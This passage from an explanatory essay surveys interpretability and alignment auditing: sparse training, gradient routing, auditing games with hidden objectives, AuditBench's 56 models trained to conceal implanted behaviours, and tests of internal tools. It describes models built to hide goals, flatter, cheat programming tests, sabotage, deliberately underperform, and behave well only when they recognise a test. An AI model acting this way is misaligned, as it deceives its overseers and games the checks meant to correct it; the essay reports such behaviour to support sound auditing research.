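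These are better tests than tracing alone, but they don't overturn the 2023 finding. To do that, researchers would have to show that edits to the located part work better, or do less damage elsewhere, than equally careful edits to other parts. Until an auditor has made that comparison, she should report separately where the wrong figure first appears and which change corrects it.

### Training with few connections

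Gao and colleagues made their quotation-mark circuit easy to find by changing how they trained the model. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron with few connections cannot easily be used in many different calculations. On 20 simple programming tasks, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

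Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. At a fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of non-zero weights constant improves both, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

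Their most persuasive result is a failure that they predicted from a circuit. One model had to close a Python list with the correct number of brackets, either one or two. It averaged a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and compared the average with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in 10 words or symbols has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly writes two closing brackets. A longer nested list, with two opening brackets in 20 words or symbols, has an average of 0.1, so the model writes only one.

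Gao and colleagues tried longer lists and found that the complete model did make this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. The pruning problems described in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* can't easily explain why the prediction succeeded, because it concerned new inputs and the unpruned model. An engineer could have used the same circuit to list the mistake under "known failure modes" before any user encountered it.

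The parts are not entirely confined to one role. In the quotation-mark circuit, the four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses nine. Only some of its nodes have the same meaning throughout the training text. More complicated tasks involve more overlap, and the components that track whether a variable holds text or a set have 100 connections. Even so, sparse models are much easier to interpret than ordinary ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of their non-zero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary networks.

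A company that wants to keep its existing model could train a sparse model to imitate it, along with "bridges" that translate activations between the two models at each layer. Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change back to the ordinary model, which then became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged. A similar experiment with colons and line breaks had a weaker effect. Both tasks were very simple, so it is too early to say whether an auditor could use a bridge to trace a wrong pension figure.

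### Assigning jobs to regions of a network

Sparse training encourages a network to have separable parts but does not specify what each part does. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each word to only a few of their many blocks, are similar. The designer chooses the number of blocks, but training normally determines which words each one handles.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let the developer assign the jobs. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Gradient routing multiplies each weight's change by a number that depends on the example:

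change in weight j = −η × Mⱼ(x) × (gradient of the loss for weight j)

Here η is the learning rate and x is the training example. If Mⱼ(x) is 0, the example does not change weight j. The developer of the answer writer could set M to 1 for a chosen region and 0 elsewhere for every example about pensions, so that those examples update only that region.

Cloud and colleagues used gradient routing to divide a network's internal representations into interpretable parts, and to remove abilities by ablating a region chosen before training. They also separated the modules responsible for different behaviours in a system trained by reinforcement learning. The abilities stayed in their regions even when the researchers routed only a limited, ad hoc selection of the relevant data. This makes the method more practical for language models, because nobody could label every sentence on a topic such as pensions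 in the training text.

Gradient routing lets a developer specify an intended function for a region inside a network, which is otherwise impossible, and an auditor can test whether the region performs it. For example, if a region is meant to handle pensions, the auditor can ablate it and ask the network about pensions and parental leave. If the network still answers the pension questions correctly, it has also learned about pensions outside that region. If its answers about parental leave get worse, the region also has a function it wasn't meant to have. The auditor should repeat the test after any further training, because unrouted examples could change both results.

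The assignment can only cover distinctions the developer thought to make. A developer training a network to recognise bears could route pictures by species, but would have no reason to route them by whether there was snow on the ground.

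## Whether knowledge of a network's internals helps auditors

Being able to list thousands of features inside the answer writer may not help an auditor discover that it rounds numbers, or why. Researchers test whether such knowledge helps by running auditing games. One team trains a model to behave in an unwanted way and usually to hide it, and investigators who haven't been told what the behaviour is try to find it. The first team knows the answer, so it can check the investigators' findings, which nobody can do reliably in a real audit.

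### A model with a hidden goal

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to seek high scores from a reward model, the program that rates replies during training in place of human judges, and to conceal this goal. Three of the four human teams auditing the model found the goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified it by inspecting features from a sparse autoencoder, one of several techniques in the exercise. With only four teams and several techniques, the results can't show how much the features contributed.

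People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI investigator that can play repeatedly. The investigator could question the model, search the training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. In one run, the internal evidence suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the investigator confirmed this by questioning the model.

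A single investigator found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and it often failed because it fixed on an early idea. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The interpretability tools and the search of the training data were both key to winning. But Anthropic had developed the investigator on this game, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

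### Fifty-six models with known secrets

AuditBench extends the game to 14 behaviours. For example, one model flatters every user, and another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally. A third writes programs that pass a known set of tests without solving the problem.

Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of these models revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further to conceal it. One method trained the model to imitate replies that hid the behaviour, and the other also penalised replies that revealed it. Combining the two implanting methods with the two concealment methods gave four versions of each behaviour, or 56 models in total.

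Sheshadri and colleagues used the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 as the investigator and ran it 16 times for each combination of audited model and tool. It could always chat with the audited model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

Three of the tools changed how the investigator queried the model. Text completion had the model continue raw text outside the chat format, user sampling had it write the user's next message, and prefilling let the investigator write the opening words of the model's reply. Each tool had a "scaffolded" version, in which a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts, guided by a hint from the investigator, and returned all the results together.

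| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| User sampling, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the network's internals, but five others do. Two of the five steer the model by adding a direction to its activations while it generates text. The other three only read activations. A sparse autoencoder lists active features, the logit lens translates intermediate activations into likely words, and an activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Of these five, the activation oracle and one kind of steering did best, each beating ordinary chat on eight of the 14 behaviours. The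 sparse autoencoder and the logit lens helped little.

This comparison put the internal tools at a disadvantage. The three that read activations were limited to 50 general prompts fixed beforehand, whereas the investigator could use the scaffolded tools to explore any suspicion. A model that favours Anthropic researchers may show no sign of this in its activations when the prompt doesn't mention Anthropic. The sparse autoencoder was also trained on the original model, before the researchers implanted anything. The results therefore rank these particular tools, and an investigator who could choose which activations to read might do better.

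Querying has worked less well in other games. Sheshadri and colleagues cite one by Taylor and others in which querying was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperform on tests.

### How the training affects the tools

How much the internal tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model. The table compares the average success rate with the five internal tools to the rate with ordinary chat.

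| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned to conceal it | Change with internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitating discreet replies | +6.7 points |
| Demonstrations | Imitating discreet replies | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Also penalising confessions | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Also penalising confessions | −3.8 points |

On the hardest models, in the last row, nine of the 12 tools of all kinds did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. Anyone who tested the tools only on the first row's models would have recommended internal access too confidently.

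Some of these differences could arise because one version of a model shows its behaviour more strongly than another. Szablewski and colleagues gave small models harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food or a tendency to bring up submarines in military discussions. To control for the strength of the behaviour, they adjusted each of their seven training methods so that the models showed a given habit about equally often. The internal tools' success still varied widely, and the best training method for one habit or base model was often not the best for another.

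Habits were much harder to identify in some models. Szablewski and colleagues trained "student" models on the ordinary replies of models that already had a habit. An activation oracle identified the habit in 16.3% of attempts with students, compared with 41.1% for models that learned it directly. The researchers suggest that the direct training data had an unnatural style that left traces in the activations, and that the students did not inherit this style. The oracle also did badly on models that acquired the habit during a rerun of their normal training, which is probably closer to how real faults arise.

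Implanting a behaviour can damage a model in ways that make it harder to interpret, so implanted behaviours may not always be easier to find than natural ones. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, examined 19 of the models with harmless habits. The logit lens revealed more about a habit in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76.

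They then trained medical models with one of three biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, and giving low doses to Asian patients. An AI investigator examined 163 of these models. All three internal tools helped it find the racial bias, but steering made the investigator worse at finding the age bias. Models that had kept more of their original ability revealed more about the racial bias and less about the gender bias. These are correlations, but they suggest that no single correction would let auditors predict results on natural models from results on artificial ones.

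Wang and colleagues also found that auditing without internal tools succeeded more often on models that mentioned their bias more often when reasoning aloud (a correlation of 0.79). An auditor should therefore trust queries least when a model gives plausible reasons that omit the bias.

Szablewski and colleagues generally got their best results by comparing a model's activations with those of the same model before it acquired the habit. They point out that many leading models have no natural counterpart for this comparison. But in some audits the developer will have one. If the answer writer began rounding numbers after extra training, for example, the auditor should ask for the version from before that training.

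### When the investigator does not use the evidence

A tool can return good evidence without improving the investigation. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Investigators may hardly use the tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never tried it.

Tools can also distract investigators. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to misconduct they had never learned, and the investigator followed these false leads. Investigators who read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with no extra tool, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation.

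Finally, the investigator may see the evidence and not understand it. When auditing the model that cheats on programming tests, the investigator saw sparse autoencoder features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but asked general questions about puzzles and code. An experienced programmer might have checked whether the model's programs worked on new inputs.

The features did help with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The investigator found this behaviour in one of 16 runs using ordinary chat, and in eight when features about AI governance and criticism of government guided its questions. However, it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion, so an auditor with good queries would not have needed the features.

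A more capable investigator might narrow the gap, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. People might also narrow it, especially with training, since technicians did much better when a course taught them a search strategy along with a functional decomposition. But an auditor won't necessarily use internal evidence well just because a developer provides it.

### Explanations that predict the effect of a change

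Auditing games are mostly about what a model does. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) study why a model behaves as it does, using behaviours that nobody implanted. They judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what will happen when the input changes.

In one of their examples, a model called Gemma explains a short program containing a function, randomNum(max, min). The function adds the second number to a random whole number below the first, so randomNum(10, 2) gives values from 2 to 11. Gemma states the range wrongly in 26 of 30 replies, typically saying that it ends at 9. When the investigator replaces the misleading input names with "a" and "b", Gemma makes the mistake in only one of 30 replies.

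An automated process found thousands of such behaviours, mainly in real conversations, and tested possible causes by editing the prompt and sampling new replies. Karvonen and colleagues turned the results into claims that a given edit would change how often a behaviour occurs. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the rate changed by at most 15.

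Another language model then estimated the probability that each claim was true. It was always given the original conversation, and in some runs it also had access to an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in sentences. The scores below are the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

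| What the predictor could use | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle as well | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural-language autoencoder as well | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder as well | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The predictor could choose which activations to examine, so the fixed prompts that hindered the tools in AuditBench cannot explain this result. The negative finding is more credible because Karvonen also led the work that introduced activation oracles.

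The tools sometimes revealed something useful. In one case, Gemma had recommended building a chatbot with MiniLM, a model that cannot write text. The researchers' edit added a reminder that a chatbot must reply in natural language. The descriptions of Gemma's activations showed no sign that it distinguished models that can write from those that can't, so the predictor correctly lowered its estimate of how likely the reminder was to matter.

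In another conversation, Gemma copied the name of a video channel from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and the predictor wrongly treated the default setting as irrelevant.

The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but gave the causal link between them for only three of 479 true claims. The descriptions also made the predictor answer more often that an edit would change nothing. That lowered its accuracy from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and raised it from 74% to 81% on those that didn't.

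Karvonen and colleagues think this explains the contrast with auditing games. An implanted behaviour can show up as an unexpected concept in the activations, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation. A natural behaviour is often a response to something in the prompt, so finding that concept in the activations is unsurprising.

The result applies only to tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and activation patching because a predictor that could intervene would be running something close to the experiment it was supposed to predict. They also did not test methods that analyse circuits or weights. Every behaviour in the study had a cause that an auditor could have found by editing the prompt, without internal tools. Auditors should usually try prompt editing first, since a complete investigation costs roughly $1 to $2.

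Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a model can report on its own internals better than an outside tool can, which would help an auditor. They trained two small models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour and each other's. Neither model predicted the effects on itself better than the other model did after the same training, so the experiment found no sign that either had special access to the causes of its behaviour.

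### Detecting a behaviour and finding its cause

An investigator succeeds on AuditBench by naming the behaviour. In the leave service, that would mean reporting that the answer writer rounds numbers. The employer may already know this from complaints and want to know which training examples or which part of the network to change. Karvonen and colleagues come closer to answering that question, but they look for causes in the prompt. They might establish, for example, that the answer writer rounds numbers only when a passage contains a table.

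Sheshadri and colleagues traced one unintended fault in their own models to its source. They scanned 11,060 records of investigations for behaviour they had not planted and found that some models carried on after their reply and wrote the user's next message. Almost all the affected models had been trained to conceal their behaviour with the method that also penalised confessions. In the data for that method, the researchers found that an average of 11.2% of the training pairs wrongly gave a user's message as the text to produce.

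They corrected the data and retrained the models. In the worst-affected model, the share of replies flagged for the fault fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the few remaining flags were false alarms. This is the replacement test applied to training data, and it gave a much firmer answer than a list of features could have. It required the training data, the records of how each model was made and the means to retrain it, but no knowledge of the network's internals.

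Outside auditors seldom have all of these. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving auditors access to both training processes and model internals, in proportion to the assurance they are expected to provide. An auditor who has to explain a failure should press for both, but if she can get only one, the training data may well be more useful.

A game could test whether investigators can find a faulty part inside a network. Researchers could use gradient routing to place an unwanted behaviour in a region they choose, and investigators would have to name the region and predict what removing it would damage. The game would probably be too easy, because ordinary training does not confine behaviours to such well-defined regions, but a tool that failed it would be hard to recommend.

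### Internal evidence in developers' own audits

Anthropic already uses auditing agents on its own models. During its audit of Claude Opus 4, one agent uncovered several behaviours by holding hundreds of probing conversations with the model in parallel. The company then described these behaviours in the Claude 4 system card, the report that accompanied the release.

The company has also tested its audit as a whole. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that a person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two harmless ones. The three models were not trained to hide their sabotage, so this was a minimum standard for the audit. A model that hid its sabotage would be harder to catch, and internal evidence might matter more in that case.

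Developers use internal tools mainly for questions that behaviour alone can't settle. According to Karvonen and colleagues, they used these tools in the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 to look for thoughts the model does not express, for example about being tested or how a grader will score it. The cards present most of these findings with caveats about how far to trust them, which is sensible because nobody has an independent record of what the model was representing.

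Even where internal tools have helped explain a strange behaviour, the explanation may not have been hard to guess without them. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases that used a natural-language autoencoder, described each behaviour to two older language models, and asked for five possible causes. In one case, a model had answered an English prompt in Russian, and the autoencoder pointed to faulty training examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose replies had not. For every case, both older models named the published cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The descriptions may have contained unintended hints, since their writers knew the answers. Still, choosing between plausible causes seems to be harder than thinking of them.

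A developer can test competing explanations of a model's behaviour by intervening on its internals. Suppose a model behaves well in a safety test, and its developer suspects this is only because an internal feature represents the situation as a test. The developer can suppress the feature, repeat the same scenarios and count how often the model misbehaves. If the rate rises, the feature is a plausible cause of the good behaviour.

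The developer should also suppress several unrelated features by a similar amount as a control, because any disturbance to a network may change its behaviour. The false confessions in AuditBench show how misleading an intervention can be without this control. An auditor reading a system card should look for the results of both the main intervention and the control, and ask for them if the card gives neither.
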